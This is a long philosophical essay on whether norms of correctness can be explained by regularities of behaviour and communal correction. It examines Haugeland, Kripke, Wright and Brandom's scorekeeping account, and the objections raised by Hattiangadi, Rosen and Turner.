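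Anti-normativism about meaning doesn't rule out other norms either. Brandom's argument was about norms implicit in practice generally, and some of these impose obligations. A bookkeeper paid to add up her firm's accounts ought to get the total right, even when she doesn't care whether she does. Anyone who tried to reduce this obligation to a regularity in what bookkeepers do would still face the normativity objection.

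## Regularities of correction and communal agreement

A bookkeeper who writes "115" for 68 + 57 can expect someone to correct her, but nobody corrects a passenger who leaves the station by an unusual exit. This difference suggests an improved regularity theory that looks for norms in how people respond to performances rather than in the performances themselves.

Brandom's example in *Making It Explicit* is a community without language. Its members beat anyone who tries to enter a certain hut without showing a leaf from the right kind of tree. They have never stated a rule about the hut, but in practice they treat entering without the leaf as incorrect. Brandom calls being correct or incorrect a normative *status*, and taking or treating something as correct or incorrect a normative *attitude*. The improved theory explains the status by the attitude, and the attitude by behaviour:

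A performance p in circumstances c is incorrect if and only if members of the community regularly punish p in c.

A *sanction* is a response that rewards or punishes a performance. To avoid using "ought", the theorist can define sanctions by their effects, as behaviourist psychologists define reinforcement. A response punishes a performance if it makes repetition less likely, and rewards it if it makes repetition more likely. Nettles around the hut would also discourage people from entering, so the theorist has to count only responses by other members of the community. And if a boy who is beaten for entering without a leaf enjoys the attention and does it again the next day, the beating is a reward by this definition. To avoid this result, the theorist would have to appeal to the usual effect of beatings.

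### Haugeland's conformists

Brandom drew on the American philosopher John Haugeland, who had imagined such a community while interpreting the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. In *Heidegger on Being a Person* (1982), Haugeland describes creatures that are "conformists". They imitate their neighbours and are censorious, meaning that they tend to suppress variation in what their neighbours do. These tendencies are innate. The creatures must be able to respond differently to different things and to change one another's dispositions, but they don't need thought or language.

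Haugeland compares the result to herds. If grazing animals merely tend to gather, they will form distinct herds with empty land between them, although chance may determine the herds' number and location. Similarly, censure draws the creatures' dispositions into clusters, with few in between. A cluster can outlast the creatures in it, because the young acquire its dispositions from the old. Haugeland calls these clusters norms, because the creatures maintain them by censuring whoever deviates.

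These norms differ from conventions as David Lewis defined them in 1969. Lewis's conventions persist because following them is rational. For example, each driver is safer keeping to the left where others do. Haugeland's creatures don't calculate, and their norms need not benefit anybody.

The improved theory is right about several cases that the simple theory got wrong. The author who keeps writing "seperate" continues her own regularity but still makes a mistake, because proofreaders correct that spelling. A falling stone is neither correct nor incorrect, because nobody trains stones. The theory also separates correctness from success. In Haugeland's example, an ape that reaches for bananas with a stick cannot misuse the stick, however clumsily it reaches, but a person who gouges a wall with a screwdriver misuses it even if it works well. The theory also allows an individual to correct himself.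 A conformist's disposition to do A in circumstances C is distinct from his disposition to censure anyone who fails to do A in C, so he can censure his own failures, which would explain why Jones crosses out "115".

It is less clear that censure is enough to create a norm. Suppose the passengers on the morning train start jeering at anyone who uses the south exit. People are now "not supposed to" use it, in Haugeland's phrase, but we can still ask whether anyone who does deserves the jeering.

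Ordinary social rules seem to involve more than regular behaviour and criticism. In *Normativity and Community*, Kusch (2002) endorses a definition by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, which builds on the work of the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart. According to Gilbert, a group has a social rule only if its members regularly do A in circumstances C, criticise those who don't, regard failing to do A as a fault, and believe that each has a *claim* on the others to do it. An observer could record the first two conditions without using normative words. To describe the last two, the observer would have to say what the members think, and their thoughts concern norms.

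### A leaf nobody has shown before

The community has beaten people only finitely many times, just as the pupil has produced only finitely many numbers. Suppose that only oak, birch and willow grow near the hut, and that only the oak has lobed leaves. The members' responses so far fit both pattern A, which is to beat anyone who doesn't show an oak leaf, and pattern B, which is to beat anyone who doesn't show a lobed leaf. If a trader from another valley then shows a maple leaf, which is lobed, pattern A requires the members to beat the trader and pattern B does not.

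| What the visitor shows | What members have done | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak leaf | let them in | let them in | let them in |
| Birch leaf | beat them | beat them | beat them |
| Willow leaf | beat them | beat them | beat them |
| No leaf | beat them | beat them | beat them |
| Maple leaf | no case yet | beat them | let them in |

Neither pattern is contrived. If the standard is the regularity in past beatings, it does not determine whether the trader may enter. As Trafford puts Brandom's point, if sanctions are treated as a matter of regularity or disposition, the gerrymandering problem recurs for the sanctions themselves.

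The theorist might wait to see whether the members beat the trader. If they do, their behaviour no longer fits pattern B exactly. But people can be wrong to beat someone. A guard at dusk might mistake a crumpled oak leaf for a birch leaf and beat the man holding it, even though the man had the right leaf and did nothing incorrect. And a thief who slips in at night without a leaf breaks the norm even if nobody catches him. Brandom concludes that a performance is incorrect if people would be *correct* to punish it, whether or not they do. If he is right, beating the trader could be a mistake under pattern B rather than evidence for pattern A.

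One could try to explain what makes a punishment correct by a second level of sanctions. Perhaps other members scold a guard who beats somebody carrying an oak leaf. But their scoldings so far fit both a pattern of scolding guards who beat people carrying oak leaves and a pattern of scolding guards who beat people carrying lobed leaves. A scolding can also be mistaken, which would call for a third level. No community has infinitely many levels of correction, so nobody corrects the people at the highest level.

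Haugeland's clusters face the same difficulty. Conformism makes the creatures act alike in like circumstances, but it doesn't settle whether showing a maple leaf is like showing an oak leaf. Haugeland answers that the creatures sort circumstances by how they respond to them, and that many norms depend on the same sorting. In chess, the rules about moving, attacking and castling all concern the same king. These connections exclude some patterns. If the members also burn oak leaves at funerals, a pattern for oak leaves has to fit the funerals as well as the beatings. But each practice adds only finitely many cases, and if no one has brought a maple leaf to a funeral, "lobed leaf" fits those cases too.

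A regularity theorist can reply that his view doesn't require sanctions to be correct. The norm consists in the members' dispositions to beat people, so if they would all beat the trader in good light, pattern A is the standard. The guard's mistake at dusk is then a departure from what members would generally do. This reply is reasonable in the trader's case, but "in good light" is the first item in a list of ideal conditions, and Boghossian argued that nobody can complete such a list without assuming the standard. The reply also makes the community's general response the final authority.

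### Kripke's sceptical solution

Kripke also appeals to the community, but he does so to explain when people are entitled to say "Jones means addition by '+'" and what use it is to say so, not to find a fact that makes Jones's "125" correct. In his "sceptical solution", he accepts that there is no such fact about Jones.

According to Kripke, other people may say that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and if his wrong answers are not too bizarre. If he answers "115" to 68 + 57, he might have forgotten to carry, but "5" could not come from any procedure they recognise. Attributing meaning in this way is useful because it tells people whom they can rely on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who wants five apples needs a grocer who is inclined to count as she does. If we consider Jones on his own,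 we can only say that he does what he is inclined to do, but once we consider him as a member of a community, others can reject an answer he is confident about.

Kripke warns against confusing this account with the theory that "plus" stands, by definition, for the function whose values nearly everyone would give. That theory applies the dispositional theory to a whole community, so at least some of his objections to the individual version would apply again, such as the objection that some numbers are too large for anyone to add.

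But the sceptical solution relies on its own norm for when to say that somebody means addition. People have applied this norm only finitely many times, so their practice so far fits both the norm of saying it when a person's answers agree with theirs and a bent norm that matches this one until 2030 and then differs. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this kind of argument against attempts to save talk of meaning by denying that it states facts. Even "Let's write a fugue!", which states no fact, has conditions of correct use. Perhaps Glenn uses it correctly if he plans to write a fugue, or perhaps that is true only until a certain date, after which he has to be planning a novel. If the sceptic is right, nothing determines which condition applies.

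George Wilson, by contrast, reads Kripke as rejecting only the idea that a speaker must first single out a property as the standard for a word. On this reading, there can still be facts about meaning, but they are settled over time as people use the word. Alexander Miller objects that the sceptic's challenge applies to this proposal as well.

Kripke's position on solitary people is also hard to assess. He allows that Robinson Crusoe can follow rules on his island, because we can apply our usual tests to him and so take him "into our community". Kusch thinks this is incoherent, since our usual tests include asking people to explain themselves, and nobody talks to Crusoe. The Wittgenstein commentators Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker defend the view that a solitary Crusoe can follow rules. In their example, he decorates his walls with a repeating pattern of a dash and three dots. If he notices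 four dots in a row, looks annoyed, compares them with a master copy and rubs one out, he has surely corrected a mistake.

Meredith Williams replies that in Crusoe's impoverished world we can't distinguish correcting a mistake from changing the rule or adding an exception to it. Perhaps the four dots were right, and Crusoe then rebelled against the old pattern. This is a good objection to Baker and Hacker, but it applies equally to the community at the hut. When one guard scolds another, an observer can't tell from their behaviour alone whether the first guard is enforcing the old rule or introducing a new one.

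### Wright on ratification

The British philosopher Crispin Wright gives the community a more fundamental role in *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1980). He argues that an individual can understand the idea of using a word correctly only by reference to an agreement that the community could reach. On his view, the community has no authority above it, and therefore no standard it could fail to meet. The correctness of a use can consist only in the community's *ratification*, or settled acceptance, of it.

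Wright denies that any pattern extends to new cases independently of the community's verdict. On his view, until the members have settled what to do about maple leaves, there is no fact about whether the trader may enter, and so no fact about whether pattern A or pattern B is the right one. If he is right, the selection objection rests on a mistaken demand that his view select one of the patterns that fit past behaviour.

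Some rules seem to acquire a definite content only as people deal with new cases. Kusch describes how he and his wife made it a rule to go running in the morning. They hadn't thought about visiting relatives, early appointments, hangovers or broadcasts of the Olympics, and they settled what the rule required only as these came up. This is harder to believe about addition. Most people would say that two forty-digit numbers have a correct sum even if nobody has ever added them, and that somebody who worked it out would discover it.

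### Who belongs to the community

Brandom's first complaint about communal theories is that a community doesn't literally assess anything. Its members do, when they beat trespassers, correct spellings and accept proofs. Speaking of the community's verdict treats the community as a large person and obscures how many individual verdicts, and whose, make up the communal one.

McDowell objected that if whatever seems right to an isolated individual is right for him, then whatever seems right to a whole community is right for it, so appealing to a community doesn't help. Kusch accepts Donna Summerfield's answer that this treats the community as a single super-individual. Each member of a community can compare what seems right to him with what others say, which an isolated individual cannot do. Simon Blackburn suggested that the isolated individual could compare his judgement with his own earlier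 ones. Michael Esfeld replied that a past self can't answer back, whereas two living people who disagree can put pressure on each other until they converge. This explains why a group has more room for error than an individual, but not how its members can be wrong about something on which they all agree.

If the communal verdict is only what most members would say, the theorist has to decide who the members are. Suppose that 40 of the 50 people in the upper village would beat the trader for her maple leaf, but only 20 of the 150 in the lower village would. Then 80 per cent of the upper village would beat her, but only 30 per cent of the two villages combined. Choosing between one village and both is like choosing between a county and a state when measuring how reliably Henry identifies barns.

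Brandom thinks that community membership is itself normative, because a member is someone who *ought* to conform to the community's norms. A visiting anthropologist may live among the members for years without being one in this sense, while a native who breaks every norm is still a member. If Brandom is right, a theorist who explains norms in terms of what members do has assumed what he wanted to explain.

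Haugeland's paper contains a possible answer to the charge of circularity. He imagines conformists that are physically like beehives. If a bee visits a forbidden flower, others sting her sisters, and this tends to suppress whatever the hive's bees were recently doing. The whole hive is the *unit of accountability*, because it is censured and changes its ways. A theorist could similarly identify a community's members by who censures whom and who changes as a result, without saying who ought to conform. This answers the charge well, but it leaves the community's boundary vague. Dogs would count as members, because people scold them and they improve. If members must also be able to censure others, infants do not count, and a traveller who joins in the censure for a week perhaps does.

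Expertise raises a similar problem. Few people can tell an elm from a beech, so majority opinion is a poor guide to what "elm" applies to. If the theorist gives botanists the last word because they are usually right about elms, he has relied on a standard of correctness. He could instead define experts as the people others in fact defer to, but people may keep deferring to an old forester whose eyesight has failed, and we want to say that they should not. Brandom concludes that an expert is someone whose verdicts people *ought* to accept.

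### When everybody is wrong

Even if a theorist could say who the community's members and experts are, they might all agree and still be mistaken. In Brandom's example, every astronomer accepts the same figure for the mass of the universe, and everyone else accepts it from them, but the figure could be wrong.

Communal agreement is more plausible as a final authority for some norms than for others. English speakers once said "a napron", but over time this became "an apron". If the new form was a mistake at first, it became correct once everyone used it. Agreement does not change facts about numbers in this way. In 1873 the mathematician William Shanks published 707 decimal places of π, and in the 1940s D. F. Ferguson discovered that the digits were wrong from the 528th place onwards. Mathematicians had accepted the wrong digits for about seventy years without making them right.

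Wright can accommodate Shanks, because he appeals to the agreement a community *could* secure and not just to its opinion at a given time. Mathematicians who checked the calculation rejected his digits. The mass of the universe is a harder case, since people might never have the instruments to detect their error. If the standard is the agreement they would reach after a perfect investigation, we need to say what makes one investigation better than another. If the standard is an agreement they could really reach, then no figure is correct unless they could agree on it. Wright accepts this consequence. His position is consistent, but it requires giving up the ordinary idea that the universe has a particular mass regardless of what anyone can find out.

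A more moderate communitarian could say that the community decides only what "mass" means, and the universe determines which figure is true. Astronomers could then all be wrong about the figure without being wrong about what the word means. Most people would describe the case this way. But it requires the meaning of "mass" to extend to things on which the community has not yet agreed correctly. The community's agreement about apples, planets and stars also fits a bent quantity that equals mass for everything they have weighed and half the mass for anything larger. If agreement alone fixes the meaning, nothing determines which quantity the astronomers are wrong about. So the moderate communitarian can allow for communal error only after solving the gerrymandering problem in some other way.

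Experience can sometimes reveal a mistake without anyone else's help. In an example from Grant Gillett, a boy alone on an island marks his pots of dried fruit with red dye. A change in his brain alters how he sees red, and he behaves as if he had used up his fruit, but later he finds more pots. A whole community with the same defect could discover its error in the same way. However, finding the pots does not show which earlier step was wrong. The boy may have misread the dye or put the fruit in the wrong pot. To choose between these descriptions, one already has to know what the red mark was supposed to indicate.

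### Thin and thick conceptions of a practice

The improved theory assumes a *thin* conception of a practice, on which a practice consists only of regularities in behaviour, including regularities of correction. On a *thick* conception, norms are inherent in what the participants do, so nobody can fully describe the practice without mentioning them. Sirichan (2024), in *Regularities and Social Practices*, defends a thick conception but warns, following Sally Haslanger, against making it too thick. If being right consists only in participating in a practice, there is no distinction between what is right and what seems right to the participants.

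Sirichan finds this fault in Peter Winch's view that a mistake is a violation of what a community has established as correct, and that other people are needed to check what an individual does. Wittgenstein mentions a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that its report is true. If the community's norms are the only source of correctness, asking one's neighbours whether one is right is like buying another copy. In a society that believes in witchcraft, people may have a word for sacrificing women but none for suppressing them. On Winch's view, it then seems to make no sense to say that their practice suppresses anybody.

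Sirichan recommends Haslanger's account, on which practices are ways of organising ourselves for some purpose or of solving a coordination problem. A practice can then fail to serve its purpose even if all its participants are satisfied with it. Such a purpose could also help with the trader at the hut. If the leaf is meant to keep out people from the next valley, where maples grow and oaks do not, then pattern A serves the purpose and pattern B defeats it. But the members have kept out only finitely many people, and their behaviour might equally serve the purpose of keeping out anyone who arrives unprepared. Sirichan does not claim to derive the purpose from behaviour, since on the thick conception norms depend on regularities but are not reducible to them. Brandom also gives up the reduction and describes the sanctions themselves in normative terms.

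## Brandom's account of implicit standards and whether it escapes the problem

An onlooker can recognise a beating without knowing what the community at the hut permits. But Brandom also considers a community that punishes an offender by no longer allowing him to attend the weekly festival. An onlooker could not identify this punishment without knowing what people were entitled to do, because the punishment is the loss of an entitlement. Brandom calls such sanctions *internal* and beatings *external*.

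An external sanction may enforce an internal one. If the offender goes to the festival anyway, somebody may throw him out. But the penalty for going could also be the loss of another entitlement, such as a share in the harvest. Brandom thinks a whole practice could work this way, so that breaking one norm only changes what other norms require or permit. He describes such a practice as "norms all the way down". Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, compares it to a game that people play for fun. Playing a card changes which cards the players may play next, and a player who refuses to follow the rules has simply stopped playing.

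### Keeping score of "This is copper"

Brandom thinks that speaking a language is a practice of this kind. Its two basic normative statuses are *commitment* and *entitlement*, which he models loosely on obligation and permission. An assertion commits the speaker to defending it if someone challenges her, and entitles her listeners to repeat it. Each participant keeps track of what everyone, including himself, is committed and entitled to. Brandom calls this *scorekeeping*, after David Lewis's comparison of a conversation to a baseball game. Unlike a baseball game, a conversation has no umpire to settle an official score, so each participant keeps a separate one.

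Suppose Ana takes a reddish metal bar to a scrap yard and tells Ben, the dealer, "This is copper." Her claim implies that the bar is a metal, conducts electricity and melts at about 1,085 °C, and it rules out the bar being steel or an electrical insulator. Inferentialists hold that relations like these give "copper" its meaning. Ben may ask how she knows, and she might answer that the bar came from a box labelled "copper". If she has no answer, Ben will stop treating her as entitled to the claim and won't rely on it when he sells the bar, which is a sanction even though it isn't a punishment in any ordinary sense.

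Suppose also that Ana thinks magnets stick to copper, while Ben knows they don't. Ben then has to keep two records of Ana's commitments:

| Claim about the bar | Ana's own view | What Ben thinks her claim commits her to |
|---|---|---|
| It conducts electricity | accepts it | follows |
| It melts at about 1,085 °C | has no opinion | follows |
| A magnet will stick to it | accepts it | ruled out |
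| It is steel | rejects it | ruled out |

Ben uses Ana's own view to predict what she will do, such as offering to prove her claim with a magnet. He uses the last column to work out what he would be accepting if he took her word. In Brandom's terms, a *de dicto* report gives the commitments a speaker acknowledges, and a *de re* report gives the commitments the reporter takes her to have made. A *de re* report can also describe things in ways the speaker would not. If Ben recognises the bar as the church's missing earth rod, he can report that Ana says *of the church's earth rod* that it is copper, even if she has never heard of the church.

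Ben now holds a magnet to the bar, and it sticks because the bar is copper-coated steel. Ana thinks this confirms her claim, and Ben thinks it refutes it. No official score settles who is right, but each distinguishes what the other takes to follow from what really follows. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom uses this distinction to explain objectivity. Scorekeepers disagree about which claims are correct, but they all distinguish what is correct from what someone merely takes to be correct, so they share "the structure, not the content" of the distinction.

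One might object that Ana and Ben mean different things by "copper", since they draw different inferences from it, and so Ana hasn't made a mistake about copper. Brandom, in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, a reply to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, says that people bind themselves by concepts without fully understanding what they have bound themselves to. Ana and Ben are both answerable to what really follows from a thing's being copper, even though neither knows all of it. He compares people in conversation to ballroom dancers, who share a dance by making different movements. *The Space of Reasons* describes a "social division of labor" in which the speaker decides whether to claim that a coin is copper but doesn't decide what that claim commits her to.

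### Statuses and attitudes

Brandom holds that normative attitudes institute normative statuses. In his reply to Habermas, he says there were no commitments or entitlements before creatures began to treat one another as having them. He does not say the same of copper, which conducted electricity long before anybody had the concept of a conductor. Ana's commitment depends on scorekeeping, but whether the bar is copper does not.

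The difficulty is to say what a normative attitude is. Ben's attitude is that he takes Ana to be *committed*, but "committed" names the status that the attitude was supposed to explain. Brandom mentions a way to avoid this by defining attitudes in terms of dispositions to reward and punish. According to Lauer, Brandom thinks such a definition is possible but not essential to his account. If he leaves it out, he explains statuses and attitudes in terms of each other.

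On Brandom's account, people's actual attitudes do not settle what is correct. A scorekeeper can be wrong to withhold an entitlement, as a guard can be wrong to beat someone. *Making Meaning* (Reinikainen 2024), a dissertation on how words get their meanings, presents the philosopher Lionel Shapiro as a critic of this part of the account. Shapiro notes that, for Brandom, meaning consists in how people *ought* to keep score, not in how they actually do. The theory therefore does not immediately reduce to a regularity theory of scorekeeping, which would face the gerrymandering problem again.

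Fossen, in *Politicizing Brandom's Pragmatism*, thinks the word "institute" is slightly misleading. On his reading, people bring statuses into play when they hold one another to account, and the statuses are in play only from the perspective of somebody who is doing so. Ben holds Ana to her commitment rather than creating it by recording it. She may protest, and their disagreement keeps the practice going. This describes an argument in a scrap yard better than the view that Ben's attitude simply produces the commitment. But it does not explain what makes Ana's commitment about copper rather than some other class of things that includes all the copper she has seen.

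### What the rigidity of a measuring rod contributes

Brandom thinks there could be no norms without regularities. In section 142 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that weighing cheese to determine its price would lose its point if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. Brandom similarly says, on page 46 of *Making It Explicit*, that there would be no practice of measuring if measuring rods changed length unpredictably. But someone who says that a table is two metres long is talking about the table, not about how rigid rods are.

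Scorekeeping likewise presupposes that people respond to things in fairly stable ways. If Ben called the same bar copper in the morning and steel in the afternoon, for no reason and without thinking that anything had changed, nobody could keep track of what he was claiming. Brandom concludes that regularities make norms possible but do not constitute them.

The distinction is sound, but a regularity theorist can accept it. The measuring rod example shows that one particular regularity isn't what a claim about length means, but some regularity could still be what makes "two metres" mean two metres.

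### The interpreter's own norms

The last chapter of *Making It Explicit* returns to gerrymandering. Brandom considers an interpreter who wants to say which norms govern a community's practice. Many different norms fit what the members do and are disposed to do. Brandom gives two reasons why this need not prevent the interpreter from choosing one.

One reason is that practices include actual things. We cannot describe hammering without mentioning hammers, and a smith's practice with his word for copper includes the copper he melts, beats and trades. Describing only his sounds and nerve impulses would leave out part of the practice. In the reply to Habermas, Brandom says people grant things a limited authority over whether some of their claims are correct. When Ben holds a magnet to the bar, he treats the bar's behaviour as a reason for or against what Ana said.

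This excludes some candidates. A word that people use while handling copper is unlikely to be about platinum, which they have never encountered, or about images on their retinas, which they do not trade. But it leaves every candidate that includes the same samples. Natural copper is a mixture of two isotopes, about 69 per cent copper-63 and 31 per cent copper-65. A Bronze Age smith who handles copper also handles a mixture of isotopes, a reddish metal and a good conductor. All four descriptions are true of his samples, but only some of them apply to a lump of pure copper-65 or to a reddish alloy he has never seen.

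Brandom's other reason is that interpreters have norms of their own. He says an interpreter uses "the norms implicit in his or her own concepts" to specify how the community's norms apply beyond what its members can correctly judge. A modern chemist counts pure copper-65 as copper. If she translates the smith's word as "copper", she will say it is true of copper-65 and false of the alloy, although he could not have tested either. She says this because she treats him as answerable to the same stuff her own word is about, as Ben does with Ana, not because she derives it from his behaviour.

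People do interpret one another this way, which explains why gerrymandered readings rarely occur to them. But the interpreter has also used her own words only finitely many times. If we ask what makes her "copper" apply to copper-65, a second interpreter could answer using his own norms, and we could then ask the same question about his words.

Facts about the world alone do not settle which inferences are correct either. Brandom points out that conditional facts do not depend on us. Long before anybody spoke, if a thing was copper, it conducted electricity. But the inference from the sentence "It is copper" to the sentence "It conducts electricity" is correct only if the sentences mean what they do, and he says that what sentences mean does depend on practices. The chemistry of copper therefore settles which inferences are correct only once "copper" stands for copper.

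### Judges and precedents

In *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), a study of Hegel, Brandom adds a historical model based on judges in a common-law system without statutes. A judge deciding whether a concept applies to a new case has only earlier decisions to go by. She selects some as precedents, sets others aside, and presents the selected ones as gradually revealing a rule that was implicit all along. Her decision then joins the record, and later judges may follow or reject it. Each judge thus has authority over later judges and is responsible to earlier ones, but later judges decide whether she met that responsibility.

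A line of New York cases about liability for injuries caused by badly made goods can illustrate the model. In 1852, a court held a manufacturer liable for selling poison labelled as a harmless medicine, although the victim had not bought it from him. Later courts extended liability to the builder of a scaffold and the maker of a coffee urn, but not to the makers of a steam boiler. In 1916, the state's highest court heard Donald MacPherson's claim against the Buick Motor Company over the collapse of a wheel on a car he had bought from a dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held Buick liable because he found in the precedents a rule about anything that is dangerous if negligently made. Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented because he found a narrower rule about things that are dangerous by nature, such as poisons.

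The disagreement resembles the one between the pupil and his teacher, except that both judges were competent and neither rule was silly. On Brandom's model, we can describe Cardozo's decision in two ways, both legitimate, and neither description can replace the other. If we look forward from 1852, the earlier decisions had not settled what to do about cars, and Cardozo helped to settle it. If we look back from a later case that follows him, the rule had been there since 1852, and Bartlett missed it.

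This improves on Wright's view that the community's verdict is final, because any later judge can reverse an earlier one. It also makes whether a decision is right depend partly on the past, since a judge who ignored every precedent would not be extending the law. But it doesn't remove the gerrymandering. Cardozo's decision added one case to the record, and the longer record still fits many rules. If later judges decide which rule was implicit, their decisions need interpreting too. Brandom accepts that no judge is the last, so the record never settles every future case.

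The model is most plausible for concepts that people develop by deciding cases, such as negligence. It is harder to apply to "+", because Jones's teachers did not leave it to later mathematicians to decide whether 68 + 57 is 125. A defender can say that the rules of arithmetic also look fixed in retrospect, but most people think they were fixed all along.

### John, Emma and the word "red"

Hattiangadi argues that Brandom's account fails by his own standards. She focuses on its starting point, proto-hominids who beat one another with sticks for incorrect performances but can't yet speak or think in concepts. Brandom says such practices come before language in the order of explanation.

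In Hattiangadi's example, John points to something and says "That's red." Emma becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances and not in others, and later punishes him. Has he violated a commitment to say "That's not blue" or a commitment to say "That's not grue"? Emma can't have had either commitment in mind, because she has no concepts. Her dispositions also don't determine which commitment he violated, if Brandom is right that there is no such thing as *the* regularity that a set of responses reinforces.

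We could suppose that Emma punishes John *because* she takes him to have committed himself to the thing's not being blue. But then she has made a judgement about John, and there must be a standard for whether it is correct. If a regularity in her behaviour supplies the standard, the gerrymandering problem returns. If her grasp of a rule supplies it, we can ask what makes her application of the rule correct, and the regress returns. So Brandom can avoid the gerrymandering problem only by describing attitudes in normative terms, which assumes what he set out to explain.

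Hattiangadi considers several replies. One is that proto-hominids can simply detect normative statuses, but this requires the statuses to exist before anybody treats anyone as having them, which Brandom denies. Another is that the interpreter settles which commitment Emma has by attributing one to her and not the other. Hattiangadi agrees that this makes sense for an anthropologist visiting a distant community, but the proto-hominids are a fiction meant to show how implicit norms can come before explicit ones. If they have norms only because we explicitly attribute norms to them, Brandom has the order of explanation backwards.

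Brandom can answer that she has confused what we need to *say* which norms someone has with what makes him have them. We need a modern language to state what the Bronze Age smith meant, but he meant it before our language existed. Brandom insists that the contents of a community's claims are the product of its own activity, not the theorist's. This answers the complaint about the order of explanation. But if the smith's activity made his word mean copper, something about that activity must have favoured copper over the other candidates, and the appeal to an interpreter does not explain what it was.

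Hattiangadi concludes that Brandom's account is "at best a sophisticated dispositionalism", though she suspects that a better dispositional theory could still support the rest of what he says about inference. Her argument is strongest against the story of the proto-hominids. It is weaker against scorekeeping between Ana and Ben, who can already speak and think, but anyone who starts with them takes the norms of a language for granted.

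### Where the norms come from

In *Who Makes the Rules around Here?* (1997), Gideon Rosen raised a related problem about the step from proto-hominids to speakers. As Reinikainen explains, Rosen begins with Brandom's commitments that we can explain conceptual norms by the simpler practices that came before them, and that we can adequately describe those practices as dispositions to sanction, without normative words. Brandom denies that we can adequately describe speech this way too, but if both commitments are right, it is hard to see why we couldn't.

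Rosen concludes that the proto-hominids have the right sort of practice only if we already describe them as having something like thoughts. If so, we cannot explain thought by norms that came first, but have to explain the two together. Brandom might be able to accept this. He tells Habermas that the concepts of claiming and fact involve each other, and that the priority he gives to claiming is "explicative", not explanatory. One can set out much of what claiming involves before mentioning facts, although talk of facts was implicit in it from the start. If the priority of norms over thought is also only explicative, Rosen's conclusion does little harm to Brandom's account, but the story about sticks then does not explain how norms arose.

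Rosen also doubts that taking something to be correct could come first and make it correct. The comparison with money makes the claim seem more sensible. A banknote is worth five pounds because people take it to be. But Hattiangadi notes that an account of money can rely on people's beliefs about it, which already have contents. Brandom cannot rely on such beliefs, because he wants to explain how beliefs can have contents at all.

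Brandom could start from norms without explaining them, as he does on the reading in Heath's *Brandom on the sources of normativity*. Every theory has to begin somewhere, and Euclid did not need to explain points by something simpler. Most of *Making It Explicit* takes norms as given and shows in detail how meaning, reference and logic could depend on them. Its success at this doesn't depend on where the norms came from.

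But Brandom also says that he wants an account of implicit norms that meets the conditions Wittgenstein's arguments established, one of which is that it must avoid gerrymandering. Hattiangadi objects that a philosopher cannot claim to meet a condition by refusing to discuss it. McDowell has a reason for his quietism, since he denies that the regress ever starts. Brandom can't give this reason because he thinks the regress is genuine.

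### Doing without implicit norms

The philosopher and social theorist Stephen Turner raises a more radical objection in *Explaining the Normative* (2010). He argues that habits, beliefs and history can explain what people do, and that philosophers create a need for norms by redescribing the behaviour in normative terms. People who believe in a taboo avoid the forbidden object, and their belief explains why, whether or not the taboo is real. Similarly, Ben's experience with magnets and his belief that Ana is committed to the bar not being magnetic explain why he refuses to pay. Whether she *really* is committed seems to add nothing to the explanation.

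Turner had already argued in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994) that nobody can show how a single implicit thing passes from one person to another. Each learner sees different examples and gets different corrections, and people with different habits may behave alike in every case they have met. The gerrymandering problem therefore also arises for learners. If Ana's and Ben's habits differ in cases neither has encountered, their agreement so far is not evidence that they share a norm.

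A defender of Brandom can answer that norms are not meant to predict behaviour. When we ask whether Ana was right about the bar, we aren't asking why she said what she did. Turner also presents his own arguments as good ones, so he seems to rely on norms of reasoning. This is a fair point against anyone who hopes to stop calling things correct, but it shows only that Turner, like everyone else, *treats* some claims as correct, not that a norm implicit in a shared practice makes them so.

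Reinikainen began his dissertation as a defence of Brandom but came to think, largely because of Turner, that we must abandon the idea of norms implicit in practices. He notes that Brandom has no direct argument for such norms. The arguments against regulism and regularism imply only that if there are norms, some of them are implicit and irreducible. Someone who finds implicit norms mysterious can accept this conditional, deny that there are implicit norms, and conclude that there are no norms of the kind Brandom has in mind.

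How serious a loss this is depends on what such a person gives up. If they give up only the claim that meaning implies an "ought", anti-normativists have already shown how to do without it. But if they give up the difference between correct and incorrect uses of words, they must accept that Ana was not wrong to call the bar copper, which hardly anyone will.

Reinikainen accepts that Brandom's approach offers a principled solution to the problem that dispositions are finite, but rejects it because of other difficulties, particularly a version of an ancient problem about justification. If a norm binds Ana only because there is a justification for it, the justification must rely on something already assumed, stop at something unjustified, or go on forever. He turns instead to Kripke's theory of reference, on which a word refers to a kind of thing because its causal history leads back to early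 samples. That theory does not need implicit norms, but it has its own selection problem, since the first samples of copper were also samples of metal and of a mixture of isotopes. He is prepared to tolerate some indeterminacy.

### Observers and interpreters

Lauer defends Brandom against two seemingly inescapable charges, that he reduces norms to behaviour and that he argues in a circle. The defence requires correcting Brandom's description of his own book. Brandom says that the first four chapters already explain how performances come to have propositional content, but Lauer replies that they describe only a complicated game. A footballer who passes to a running teammate affects what other players may do, but does not say anything.

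Later chapters add the two sets of books and the distinction between what is correct and what someone takes to be correct. Critics say this still isn't enough. An observer who merely records who accepts what will see two differing sets of attitudes but no fact about who is right. As Daniel Laurier put it, even if every rational speaker needs some notion of objective correctness, it does not follow that the notion applies to anything.

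Lauer thinks this criticism requires something no observer could have. Suppose someone watches the scrap yard through a camera and notes only that Ana accepts "This is copper" and Ben rejects it. Nothing in her notes makes either of them wrong. If the observer then asks whether the bar is copper, she has to use her own beliefs about copper and magnets, and now she can see that Ana has made a mistake. She has changed from an observer into an *interpreter*, who keeps score with the people she is watching. In Lauer's view, the last chapter of *Making It Explicit* makes this change of standpoint, and the rest of the book depends on it.

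On this reading, the account is not reductive, because no description from outside can replace the interpreter's judgement about what is correct. Lauer thinks it isn't circular either, because the outside description specifies only what people must do to count as talking, not what they say. Similarly, someone can say what counts as a proper serve in tennis without playing. He compares the observer to somebody on a diving platform in the middle of a swimming pool. She can see the shape of the pool and patterns among the swimmers that they can't see, but she can't swim from up there.

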